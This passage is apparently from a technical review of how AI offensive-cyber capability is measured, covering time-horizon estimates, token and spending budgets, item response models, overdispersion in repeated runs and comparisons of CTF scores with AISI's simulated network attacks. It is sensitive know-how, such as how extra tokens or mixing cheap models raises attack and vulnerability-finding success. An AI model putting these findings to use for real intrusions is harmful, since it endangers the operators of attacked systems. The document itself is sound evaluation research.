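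AISI's estimate of the doubling time changed nearly as much, from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. AISI checked the newer figure by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but it doesn't test the choice of tasks or the human completion times, which are the same for every model.

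### More tokens or another attempt

The token limits in these studies are low for recent models. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and, according to The Decoder, 10.5 hours with ten million. That gain of 1.8 doublings equals about ten months of progress if horizons double every 5.7 months. Lyptus took this as a sign that its main results underestimate how fast models are improving.

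But the larger token budget may not explain all of the improvement. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that Lyptus reran only the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed and kept the earlier successes in the total. The failed tasks therefore got a second attempt as well as more tokens, and the model would probably have solved some of them on a second attempt with the original two million tokens.

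The size of this effect depends on how closely the two attempts resemble each other. Let *P* be the chance of success in one attempt at a task of a given human length, and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task. If a task counts as solved when either attempt succeeds, the chance of solving it is

$$P_2=P+(1-\rho)\,P(1-P)$$

The second attempt is independent of the first if ρ is 0, and doesn't help if ρ is 1, because the model always fails again where it failed before. The table starts from a horizon of 3.1 hours and β = 0.7, and adds a second attempt with no extra tokens.

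| Correlation ρ | Chance of solving a 3.1-hour task | New 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 7.4 hours |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 5.0 hours |
| 1 | 50% | 3.1 hours |

With a flatter slope of 0.5 and independent attempts, the second attempt alone would raise the horizon to 10.5 hours, which would account for the entire observed gain. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a task that a model fails is probably among the harder tasks of its length. In METR's software data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were unanimous (all successes or all failures), compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent given the time humans take on the task. If hacking is similar, a second attempt explains some of the gain and extra tokens explain much of the rest. Rerunning the same failures with two million tokens would show how much each contributes.

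Reusing the same runs is a cheaper way to isolate the effect of the budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) capped spending at $2.10 per attempt on 39 Cybench tasks, with three attempts at each. It then calculated the score under a lower cap by counting only the successes reached within that amount. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86.4% under the full cap and 76.1% under a cap of $0.80. The difference is about 12 of 117 runs, and none of it comes from another attempt. The method works well here because the agents weren't told their budget. An agent told it had only $0.80 might have taken a quicker approach.

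Raising the spending cap helped some models more than others. GPT-5.5 had already solved most of its successful tasks below the lower cap, while Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash still had clear room to improve. This is a model-by-condition effect, so the gap between two models depends on where the evaluator sets the cap.

Which model does better also depends on whether the limit is in tokens or dollars. At $2.10 per attempt, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat Claude Opus 4.8 by ten percentage points, but it made an average of 145 tool calls to Claude's 24. A limit on tool calls like the one Peters used would have hurt DeepSeek much more. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time cost $12.50 each with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore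 give DeepSeek many more attempts, an advantage that disappears when both models get the same number of tokens.

AISI has some evidence that its conclusions hold when the token budget changes. It matched each open model to an older closed model that performed about as well on 70 tasks, with five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each. The matches stayed the same with 50 million tokens per task on the full suite of 96 tasks. This supports AISI's estimate that the open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, but it doesn't show that the time horizons would stay the same, since all the models may have improved together.

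### When models solve the longest tasks

AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens partly because, without the limit, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Researchers can't use a logistic curve to estimate where success falls to 50% or 80% unless the model fails some tasks. If a model solves every task, increasing *h* always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite.

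Six tasks in AISI's suite have human times of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Suppose for simplicity that all six take ten hours, that β is 0.7 and that a model attempts each one once. The chance that it solves all six depends on its true horizon:

| True 50% horizon | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2% |
| 20 hours | 9% |
| 40 hours | 27% |
| 80 hours | 50% |
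| 160 hours | 70% |

Six successes are strong evidence against a horizon of ten hours, but they barely help distinguish a horizon of 80 hours from one of 160. Repeating the attempts adds less evidence than it seems to, because a model that solves a task once will often solve it again. Only longer or harder tasks would put an upper limit on the estimate.

Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. The limit caused that failure, so a time horizon that includes it partly measures how efficiently the model uses tokens. Both models' estimated horizons were well above the earlier trend, but the upper ends of their error bars were very high, and AISI could not tell whether the results marked a lasting acceleration.

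The token limit for the narrow tasks keeps old and new models comparable but understates what an attacker could do. The shortfall is probably growing, because AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens. In a larger AISI test on a simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the narrow-task limit, and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

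Saturation also contributed to the dispute over whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. Epoch AI explains that both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which hid a large difference in their ability to develop exploits. Some comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was about as good as GPT-5.5.

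METR has the same difficulty with software. Its tasks go up to about 30 hours, and its fitting rule excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows this rule. METR's public series of horizons ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

No newer numerical horizon for hacking seems to have appeared by early December 2026. AISI's July comparison of open and closed models gives success rates and the gap in months. Its latest test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), ran the models on a simulated network with their cyber safeguards switched off. Outside researchers usually can't switch these safeguards off, so it is harder for them to extend the series of horizons. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. A curve fitted to those results would give two of the stronger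 models horizons close to zero.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Some evidence from hacking supports this. First solve times predicted agents' results well on Cybench in 2024, and Peters's curves fitted reasonably well by the usual standard for logistic regression. But the formula also assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time, and neither result establishes that.

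Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's software tasks. They let the data determine how difficulty changes with human time, requiring only that it never falls:

$$\operatorname{logit}P=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α is the ability of model *j* and *f* is a smooth curve shared by all the models. If METR's assumption were right, *f* would be a straight line. *f* was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was on average hardly more difficult for the models than a three-minute one. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

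Nobody appears to have published the same test for hacking tasks. A similar flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes would matter a good deal, since Peters's six minutes and AISI's 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 both fall in that range, but the flat stretch could also lie elsewhere. In the Peters and Lyptus task sets, the shortest tasks mostly involve writing a command, while the longer ones involve solving a CTF challenge or, in the Lyptus study, exploiting a real vulnerability. The kind of work therefore changes as tasks get longer, and a single straight line may fit the transition badly.

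Human completion time can also be a weak predictor of success at every task length, which makes the fitted slope shallow. Clark describes a study by MIT researchers of some 3,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs, unrelated to hacking. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the task length at which leading models succeeded 50% of the time grew from three or four hours to a week, and the length at which they succeeded 70% of the time grew from one minute to one hour. Taking a week as 40 working hours, these figures imply a β of only 0.11 at first and 0.16 later. The 50% horizon grew about elevenfold, but by the same formula the success rate on a task of three and a half hours rose only from 50% to 64%, a far smaller change than a reader would infer from the horizons alone.

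Poor human timings produce shallow slopes too. If some tasks labelled one hour take people ten minutes and others take a day, models will succeed on some and fail on others, and the average curve will look flat even if true human time predicts success perfectly. METR had several engineers attempt most tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded, but it relied on expert estimates for 29% of tasks. AISI has only a few human baselines for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models.

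AISI concedes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard. It still uses time horizons because it considers human baselines more objective than other difficulty ratings, and because horizons let it track a trend. For Peters, the main advantage is that policymakers can understand a statement such as "current models can sustain a 6-minute offensive task half the time". None of these reasons requires human completion time to match difficulty for models exactly, but Peters's depends on the public knowing the success rate and token limit behind the number.

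Evaluators who doubt the human times can estimate each model's ability from its pattern of successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian did this for the software tasks, using human time only to help estimate task difficulty, and rescaled the abilities to match METR's units. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons (*R*² = 0.996), and closer to them than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own improved statistical model. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how the models' ability has grown, even where its figures in minutes and hours are wrong.

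## Item response models fitted to security results

Estimating difficulty from the models' own successes and failures, as Nguyen and Fithian did for software, requires results from many models on many tasks, preferably with several runs of each pairing. The best security data of this kind come from vulnerability detection, in which a model reads source code and reports flaws without having to exploit them. AISLE, which develops AI vulnerability scanners, has fitted item response models to two such data sets.

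Simecek, Čadek and Buran (2026), in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, ran 50 language models ten times each on 50 CVEs, which are publicly catalogued software flaws. They chose flaws that a model might find on one run and miss on the next. The strongest model found an expected 26.7 of the 50 in a single pass. Their fit gives each model three abilities instead of one. The usual formula for this is

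$$\operatorname{logit}P_{ij}=\lambda_{j1}\theta_{i1}+\lambda_{j2}\theta_{i2}+\lambda_{j3}\theta_{i3}-z_j$$

where the loadings λ give how much flaw *j* draws on each ability and *z* is its difficulty. In this form, 50 models and 50 flaws require about 350 parameters, estimated from 2,500 counts between zero and ten.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler statistical model. It contains 95 flaws that AISLE's own system discovered in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Ten inexpensive models each scanned the affected files four times with a generated briefing about the code and four times without it, for a total of 7,600 runs. A larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, judged whether each report described the right flaw.

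Simecek and colleagues then compared the Rasch model with the two-parameter model, each in two versions. The binomial version treats the four passes as independent trials, each with the chance of success that the formula predicts. The beta-binomial version allows more variation than the binomial does (overdispersion). They scored each version by its expected log predictive density (ELPD), an estimate of how well it would predict data left out of the fit, where higher is better.

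| Statistical model | ELPD | Distance behind the best | Standard error of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch, beta-binomial | −1769.1 | 0 | – |
| Two-parameter, beta-binomial | −1774.7 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Two-parameter, binomial | −1879.5 | 110.4 | 21.1 |
| Rasch, binomial | −1924.1 | 155.0 | 21.4 |

Allowing for overdispersion greatly improved the predictions, and once it was included, letting discrimination vary between flaws did not improve them further. But in the binomial versions, which ignore overdispersion, the two-parameter model is about 45 points ahead of the Rasch model. An analyst who used only those versions could therefore have concluded that the flaws differ in discrimination, when the extra parameters were mostly absorbing overdispersion.

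The result is weak evidence that discrimination is equal, since ten models are too few to show moderate differences. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination using up to 192 models. Overdispersion between runs can't explain their finding, because they collected only one response per model and question.

### What overdispersion measures

In the beta-binomial model, each pairing of a model and a flaw has its own chance of success, *q*, scattered around the chance *p* that the formula predicts:

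$$q_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa p_{ij},\,\kappa(1-p_{ij})\big),\qquad y_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\,q_{ij})$$

The two beta parameters add up to κ, and a large κ keeps *q* close to *p*. Two runs of the same pairing then have a correlation of 1/(κ + 1), and the variance of the number of successes in *n* runs is

$$np(1-p)\left(1+\frac{n-1}{\kappa+1}\right)$$

A smaller κ therefore means that repeated runs agree more than the binomial model predicts. (Simecek and colleagues describe it the other way round in one sentence, but their results fit this reading.)

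*Silent Failures* gives κ as about 6.8. If κ is defined as in HoF-Bench, which shares its three authors, the correlation between runs is 0.13 and the variance over ten runs is about 2.2 times the binomial variance. Ten runs would then estimate a model's ability about as precisely as four or five independent runs.

| Runs per pairing | Variance relative to binomial | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
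| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 13.7 | 7.3 |

A model's repeated runs of one task provide at most as much information as κ + 1, or 7.8, independent runs. After about ten runs of a task, an evaluator would learn more about general ability by spending the money on new tasks.

The overdispersion formula works equally well whether runs influence one another or are independent. If they are independent, the overdispersion comes from some models being better or worse at particular flaws than their overall ability predicts. In that case, with κ at 6.8 and a predicted chance of 50%, the actual chances have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Hardy and colleagues included this model-by-task variation in their equation, but a one-dimensional model leaves it out.

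Runs can also depend on one another directly, as when an overloaded server, like the one in Erdem's test, spoils a whole batch. A single total per pairing can't separate the two causes, but spreading the runs over several days could, because a temporary fault would make runs from the same day more alike than runs from different days.

Overdispersion also explains how a scanner can miss a flaw repeatedly. If a model's predicted chance of finding a flaw is 20% and that prediction is exact, ten independent runs will all miss it 11% of the time. With κ at 6.8, they will all miss it 25% of the time, because for some models the actual chance is well below 20%.

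Switching to another model is then better than running the same one again. If the predicted chance of finding a flaw is 50%, four runs of one model all miss it 11% of the time, while single runs of four equally strong models all miss it 6% of the time, provided that the models' deviations from the prediction are unrelated. In *Silent Failures*, the strongest single-pass model needed $41 of repeated scanning for at least an 80% chance of finding 45 flaws, while a mixture of cheap models met the same target for under $1. The advantage was smaller in HoF-Bench, where twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, and four passes of GPT-5.6 luna, the best single model, found 65 for $128.

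These results don't require several dimensions of ability. A one-dimensional model with overdispersion also predicts that a mixture will beat repetition.

### What carries over from detection to exploitation

The method carries over to hacking benchmarks, since a flag captured in six of ten runs is the same kind of count as a flaw detected in six of ten scans. The warning against treating repeated runs as independent evidence of ability also applies. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same pattern on the AIME 2025 mathematics test and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Adding overdispersion markedly improved the fit on both. The order of the agents hardly changed (rank correlations were at least 0.995), but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. For hacking benchmarks, that understatement would matter most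 when two models have close scores.

The numbers probably don't apply to other settings. AISLE selected the 50 flaws in *Silent Failures* because detection varied between runs, so κ describes that selection, not vulnerabilities in general. A HoF-Bench scanner also starts with one to seven files that include the vulnerable one. An agent attacking a live target has to find the vulnerable part itself, and one early mistake may ruin every later step. These differences could make its results vary more or less between runs than a scanner's do.

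Scoring also differs, since a CTF flag is either right or wrong, while HoF-Bench relies on a language model's judgement. The judge was not told which model had written each report, but it was an OpenAI model, as were five of the ten scanners. If it favours reports in a familiar style, it adds a model-by-condition effect that CTF scoring avoids.

### Several skills in one task

The Rasch model makes the number of solved tasks all that matters for estimating ability. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the converse: if the total contains everything the results can tell us about ability, and tasks are locally independent, the Rasch model must hold. Compare two sets of results that are identical except that one has task *j* solved and task *k* failed, while the other has the reverse. The totals are equal, so the relative probability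 of the two sets can't depend on ability:

$$\frac{P_j}{1-P_j}\cdot\frac{1-P_k}{P_k}=\text{constant}$$

In the one-dimensional Rasch model, the log-odds of success on any two tasks differ by the same amount at every level of ability.

Under the Rasch model, no two tasks can have negatively correlated results across AI models, so evaluators can check a benchmark for such pairs. Truong and colleagues used these correlations to look for faulty questions in nine benchmarks, none of which tested hacking, and reviewers confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. In a CTF benchmark, a negative correlation might come from a broken task or from two tasks that suit different kinds of AI model. Positive correlations wouldn't prove that the tasks measure only one skill, since several skills that tend to improve together would also produce them.

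The three-ability formula adds the abilities together, so great strength in one can make up for weakness in another. But a hacking agent that must decompile a program before it can attack the program's encryption has to succeed at both steps, so multiplying the chances of success at each step is more realistic for such a task.

| Agent's margin over the task, in logits | Abilities averaged | Both steps required |
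|---|---|---|
| 0 in reverse engineering, 0 in cryptography | 50% | 25% |
| +3 in reverse engineering, −3 in cryptography | 50% | 5% |

An item response model that assumes strength in one skill can offset weakness in another would overrate an agent with uneven skills. Benchmarks made of self-contained puzzles can partly avoid this problem, but benchmarks that require an attack on a whole network can't.

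AISLE argues that security skills are uneven across models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, it reports trying a range of models on a few tasks related to Anthropic's published discoveries and finding that the rankings "reshuffled completely across tasks". But with so few tasks, chance could reshuffle the rankings even if the models differed only in general ability.

HoF-Bench has more data, but Simecek and colleagues didn't test for several dimensions because they considered four passes too few. They found large differences between programming languages. With the briefing, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. The pattern held within a single class of flaw: on average, 8.1 of the ten models found each authorization or authentication flaw in JavaScript, compared with 3.0 in C. A single dimension can account for these differences if C code is harder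 for every model, but not if some models are relatively good at C and others at JavaScript. It would therefore be useful to check whether the models' ranking changes between languages.

Refusals may also add a dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in models' abilities across their safety benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. One of the three was how strictly a model refuses requests. A single ability score from a hacking benchmark run on public models would mix refusal strictness with hacking skill.

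### Subtasks and families of models

Local independence fails when tasks share a starting point, as Cybench's subtasks and DeepRed's checkpoints do. A testlet model deals with this by giving each model an extra term for each group of related items:

$$\operatorname{logit}P_{ij}=\theta_i-b_j+u_{i,g(j)}$$

Here *g*(*j*) is the group containing item *j*. If an agent misreads the website in MOTP, *u* is low for all five subtasks, and the five failures don't count as separate evidence of low ability in the fit. Five subtasks whose results have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

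*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) used a testlet model for language models that mark short answers. It also describes a check that would suit small security data sets. The analyst generates artificial results from the fitted model, refits the model to those results and checks whether it recovers the original abilities and difficulties. If it doesn't, the data are too sparse for that model. Successful recovery shows that the estimation works, though the model's assumptions may still be wrong.

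Models can be related, just as tasks can. Half the scanners in HoF-Bench come from OpenAI, and models from one developer may share training data and blind spots. A flaw that all five OpenAI scanners miss looks hard, but they may have missed it for the same reason. Evaluators can refit the item response model with each developer's models left out in turn and see how much the difficulty estimates change. They should also resample whole model families instead of single models when they calculate error bars.

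*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which AI results differ from the human exams that the standard estimation tools were built for, including clustered abilities, far fewer test-takers and far more items.

### Few models and many tasks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect of having few test-takers. They split their AI models into two random halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first. They then looked at the same questions in the second half.

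| Share of discrimination retained in the other half | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 28% | 38% |
| Fit with priors | 68% | 76% |

Most of the apparent quality of the best questions in the ordinary fit was therefore due to chance. Priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, removed much, but not all, of the exaggeration. Each half of the sample had nearly 100 models.

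Security data sets are much smaller. The *Measurement Data Bank*, a public collection of task-by-task results from Stanford's AIMS lab, has 15 leaderboard submissions for NYU CTF Bench and five for ExploitGym, a benchmark of working exploits. Splitting either set in half would leave too few submissions to estimate discrimination.

Good predictions do not show that the task parameters are reliable. AIMS's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, an analysis of a command-line benchmark, fits a Rasch model to the results of seven AI models on 89 tasks. On held-out results, the fit gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure 88% of the time. A fit can predict this well by separating easy tasks from hard ones, even if it places the seven models poorly. Adding test-takers does not solve every problem either. AIMS's *Terminal-Bench* covers an earlier version of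 the benchmark with 192 test-takers, but 22 of them had the same outcome on every task, so their abilities have no finite estimate.

Errors in discrimination estimates do more harm when evaluators use the estimates to choose tasks. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a two-parameter model to results from repairing vulnerable code, a defensive task. After each round, the system uses the estimates to select or create the tasks that should reveal most about the agents. This gave comparable ability estimates with up to 29.5% fewer tasks. But the system aims for new tasks with discriminations near the top of the estimated range, where chance is most likely to have inflated the estimates, and it has at most 18 test-takers (nine models and two harnesses). Its Bayesian fit should reduce the inflation.

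Their equation also gives each task one difficulty for both harnesses. If a task is harder in one harness, this shared value distorts the agent's estimated ability, which then affects which tasks the agent gets next. Adaptive testing therefore depends more on invariance than a fixed benchmark does, because agents attempt different tasks.

### Adding a harness's ability to a model's

The item response model in *Agent psychometrics* adds a scaffold's ability to a language model's, so it can predict the results of a combination of the two that nobody has run.

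*Agent psychometrics* tested the additive model on results from four coding benchmarks. The first test held out random results and compared the additive model's predictions with those of an ordinary item response model, which gives each combination of AI model and scaffold its own ability. The second held out whole combinations whose AI model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data. This second test was possible only for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, because every AI model in the other two benchmarks was run in the same scaffold.

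The additive model predicted results for unseen combinations significantly better than each task's average success rate did, so a model's record in other scaffolds helps forecast its results in a new one. This is a much weaker claim than additivity, because predictions can beat the average even if some models do far better in certain scaffolds than the additive model predicts. The accuracy measure also depends on how the predicted probabilities are ranked, not on whether they are correct.

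Cybench's old results show how the additive model can fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tied with structured bash, so the additive model predicts another tie with the pseudoterminal, but Claude solved twice as many tasks as GPT-4o there. The counts are too small to reject additivity, but an error of that size would matter to anyone choosing between Claude and GPT-4o. Nobody seems to have tested additivity on a hacking benchmark with enough runs to tell whether it holds.

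### A variance analysis of penetration-testing agents

*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project by Ho, comes closer to offensive work. Ho ran four models in OpenAI's Codex on Kali Linux against two simulated targets, a business website and a water-treatment plant. Each model had one 30-minute run per target. Ho applied generalizability theory, which divides the variance in scores among its sources and estimates how well the results would generalize to other targets.

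The scores in that analysis measure operational safety, meaning whether the agent kept the service running and avoided exposing data or making dangerous changes. The choice of AI model accounted for 75.0% of the variance in scores, the interaction between model and target for 22.2%, and the target for 2.8%. These figures are weak evidence of hacking skill. Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen3 found almost no vulnerabilities and tied for the highest safety scores, presumably because they did so little.

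Ho also reports how many of the known vulnerabilities each agent found, which is closer to offensive capability.

| | Website | Water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 7 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 8 of 11 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 of 11 | 1 of 10 |

The same calculation on these shares attributes about 60% of the variance to the model, 40% to the interaction and none to the target. Much of the interaction comes from GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, which led on the website and did badly at the water plant. Each cell has only one run, so the water plant result could reflect a lasting weakness with industrial systems or a single bad run. Ho rightly warns against treating the results as a leaderboard. Since every run used the same harness and machine, the analysis can't show whether either gives any model an advantage.

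### The nearest tests of invariance

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested offensive cyber results for DIF or measurement invariance across tools, harnesses or environments. The experiments described earlier found that all three affect scores, but none estimated how task difficulties change after controlling for ability.

HoF-Bench comes nearest within security, because all ten models scanned all 95 flaws both with and without the briefing. Over four passes, 493 of the 950 model-flaw pairings succeeded without the briefing and 514 with it, a difference that chance could explain. The models ranked almost the same in both conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The number of flaws that every model missed fell from 16 to 11 with the briefing, which may mean that it helped with particular flaws. Simecek and colleagues did not test this flaw by flaw, but they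 have released the run records, so others can. With 40 runs per flaw in each condition, such a test would detect only very large shifts, of about 1.25 logits or more.

The most thorough test of this kind on language models concerns translation. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 general-knowledge questions in seven languages. They fitted separate item response models for each language and compared the estimates using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the items fall in the same order in every language and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

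On the mathematics problems, *W* in the two-parameter model was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, so difficulty was moderately stable and discrimination was barely stable. Noise in the estimates doesn't seem to explain the instability, because random halves of the models gave similar estimates within each language.

Dhar and colleagues then tested for differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. They used these to put each language on the English scale, then tested the remaining questions for further shifts. The instability came from particular questions rather than whole languages.

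The same procedure would work for hacking tasks, with containers in place of languages. But it is better to choose anchors by what a task requires than by how stable it looks in the data, which is partly circular because a task may look stable by luck. For example, a cryptography puzzle that needs only Python is a natural anchor, provided the logs show that no agent used anything else.

Using discrimination to choose questions can make a shortened benchmark rank models less accurately. Dhar and colleagues selected the most informative half of the general-knowledge questions and checked whether models held out of the fit kept their order from the full test. The median rank correlation was 1.00 when they selected by difficulty alone and 0.83 when they also used discrimination. A short CTF benchmark chosen for its high discrimination in one harness might similarly misrank models in another.

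### A crossed experiment on hacking tasks

A direct test of invariance would run every model on every task in every condition, with repeats. The following design is large enough to detect effects that would matter in practice.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Models | Eight, from at least four developers, with refusals switched off or recorded separately |
| Machines | Two: Ubuntu with basic tools, and Kali with a full toolkit |
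| Harnesses | Two: a plain coding agent, and a minimal harness with one command-line tool |
| Tasks | 60 new ones: 20 each in web, reverse engineering and cryptography |
| Runs | Ten per combination, two on each of five days |

That makes 19,200 runs. The experiment would cost at most $14,400 at the limit of $0.75 per run that Dhakal and colleagues used, or $57,600 at the $3 limit that Milner and colleagues used. Both machines should let the model download software, so that it can install tools, but not search the web, where it could look up solutions. A competent person should solve each task on both machines beforehand to catch broken downloads and wrong filenames. The flags should be random and new for every run.

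The tasks should be neither too easy nor too hard, since a task that every model always solves, or never solves, can't reveal an effect. Evaluators can judge difficulty from pilot runs with other models. They should not choose tasks by how much the machine affected the pilot results, and they should name the anchor tasks before the main runs begin.

Each task would have 160 runs on each machine across the eight models and two harnesses. For a task with a success rate near 50%, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.6 logits. If overdispersion is as strong as in *Silent Failures* and the deviations differ between machines, the detectable shift rises to about 0.9 logits. Testing 60 tasks also requires a stricter threshold than testing one, but the design would still easily detect a task that becomes two logits easier because the machine has the right program. Comparing how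 much two models gain from the better machine is more precise because it uses all 60 tasks, and a difference of about half a logit would be detectable even with the same overdispersion.

The analyst would start with ability and difficulty alone, then add a shared shift for each machine and harness, task-by-condition terms and model-by-condition terms. After each step, the analyst would check whether the addition improves predictions for held-out combinations of model, task and condition. The analyst must hold out all ten runs of a combination together, because otherwise the fit could predict the held-out runs from other runs of the same combination.

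| Terms needed for good predictions | Consequence for benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Shared shift only | Adding a constant in logits converts results from one condition to the other |
| Task-by-condition terms as well | Models keep their order on the same tasks, but the effect on totals depends on the mix of tasks |
| Model-by-condition terms as well | The order of the models may depend on the condition |

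The machine and the harness may also interact, as they probably did when extra prompting hurt agents in the well-equipped environments used by Merves and colleagues. The design can estimate this interaction because it includes all four combinations of machine and harness. It is less suited to testing whether a condition changes discrimination, because eight models are too few for that.

The analyst could check the logs to see whether a gain on Kali came from the added programs or from an exposed flag, and could repeat the fit using only solves that passed an audit. Rerunning a subset of tasks with a higher token limit would show whether the sparse machine mainly slows agents down. If agents on Ubuntu catch up when they have more tokens, they were able to get the tools they needed but ran out of tokens under the original limit.

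Some of this is possible with existing results. Merves and colleagues have run the same challenges on Kali and Ubuntu, so publishing those results task by task would let others look for large task-by-machine effects. The AIMS collection includes ExploitGym results with a two-hour limit alongside the main ones, which would allow a similar comparison of time limits, though with only five submissions.

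## Comparison of benchmark scores with cyber ranges, real systems and human use

A benchmark could give the same results on every machine and in every harness and still measure something other than hacking ability. To find out what it measures, researchers compare its scores with scores on other tests and with outcomes outside testing. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same construct, such as a set of CTF tasks and a simulated network attack. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with tests of other constructs, such as medical knowledge. Criterion evidence is a relationship between the score and an outcome that matters in itself, such as whether attackers who use the model break into more companies.

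*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 1959 design by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske that measures each of several constructs by several methods. Suppose that hacking and coding are each tested with a multiple-choice quiz and an agent test. If the hacking agent test correlates at 0.8 with the coding agent test but only at 0.5 with the hacking quiz, the shared method matters more to the scores than the shared subject.

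### The same models on puzzles and networks

AISI tests the same models on CTF tasks and cyber ranges. Its suite of 95 CTF tasks tests single skills at four levels of difficulty. A range called The Last Ones simulates a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines. The agent starts without passwords and has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the results for two of the strongest models of spring 2026.

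| | Expert CTF tasks | Network attack completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 attempts | About 22 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 attempts | About 22 of 32 |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the puzzles and Mythos Preview did slightly better on the network, but chance could easily explain both differences. If two models each had a 25% chance of completing the network attack and made ten attempts each, their totals would differ by at least one about 79% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for the completion rate on the network are 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview. To distinguish a 20% completion rate from a 30% one with 80% power, AISI would need about 290 attempts per model.

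The gap on the CTF tasks is probably just as small. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on the expert tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts, for example five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If there were 105 attempts, GPT-5.5 led by three successful attempts.

AISI's figures for Mythos Preview have changed by more than that. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a score of 73% on expert tasks. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. Even that difference could be due to chance. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range based on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

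When models differ more, their results on the two tests show some agreement. GPT-5.4 scored 19 points below GPT-5.5 on the expert tasks, and it averaged no more than 16 steps on the network, compared with about 22 for GPT-5.5. But newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so an older model's lower scores on both tests are weak evidence that both measure hacking ability.

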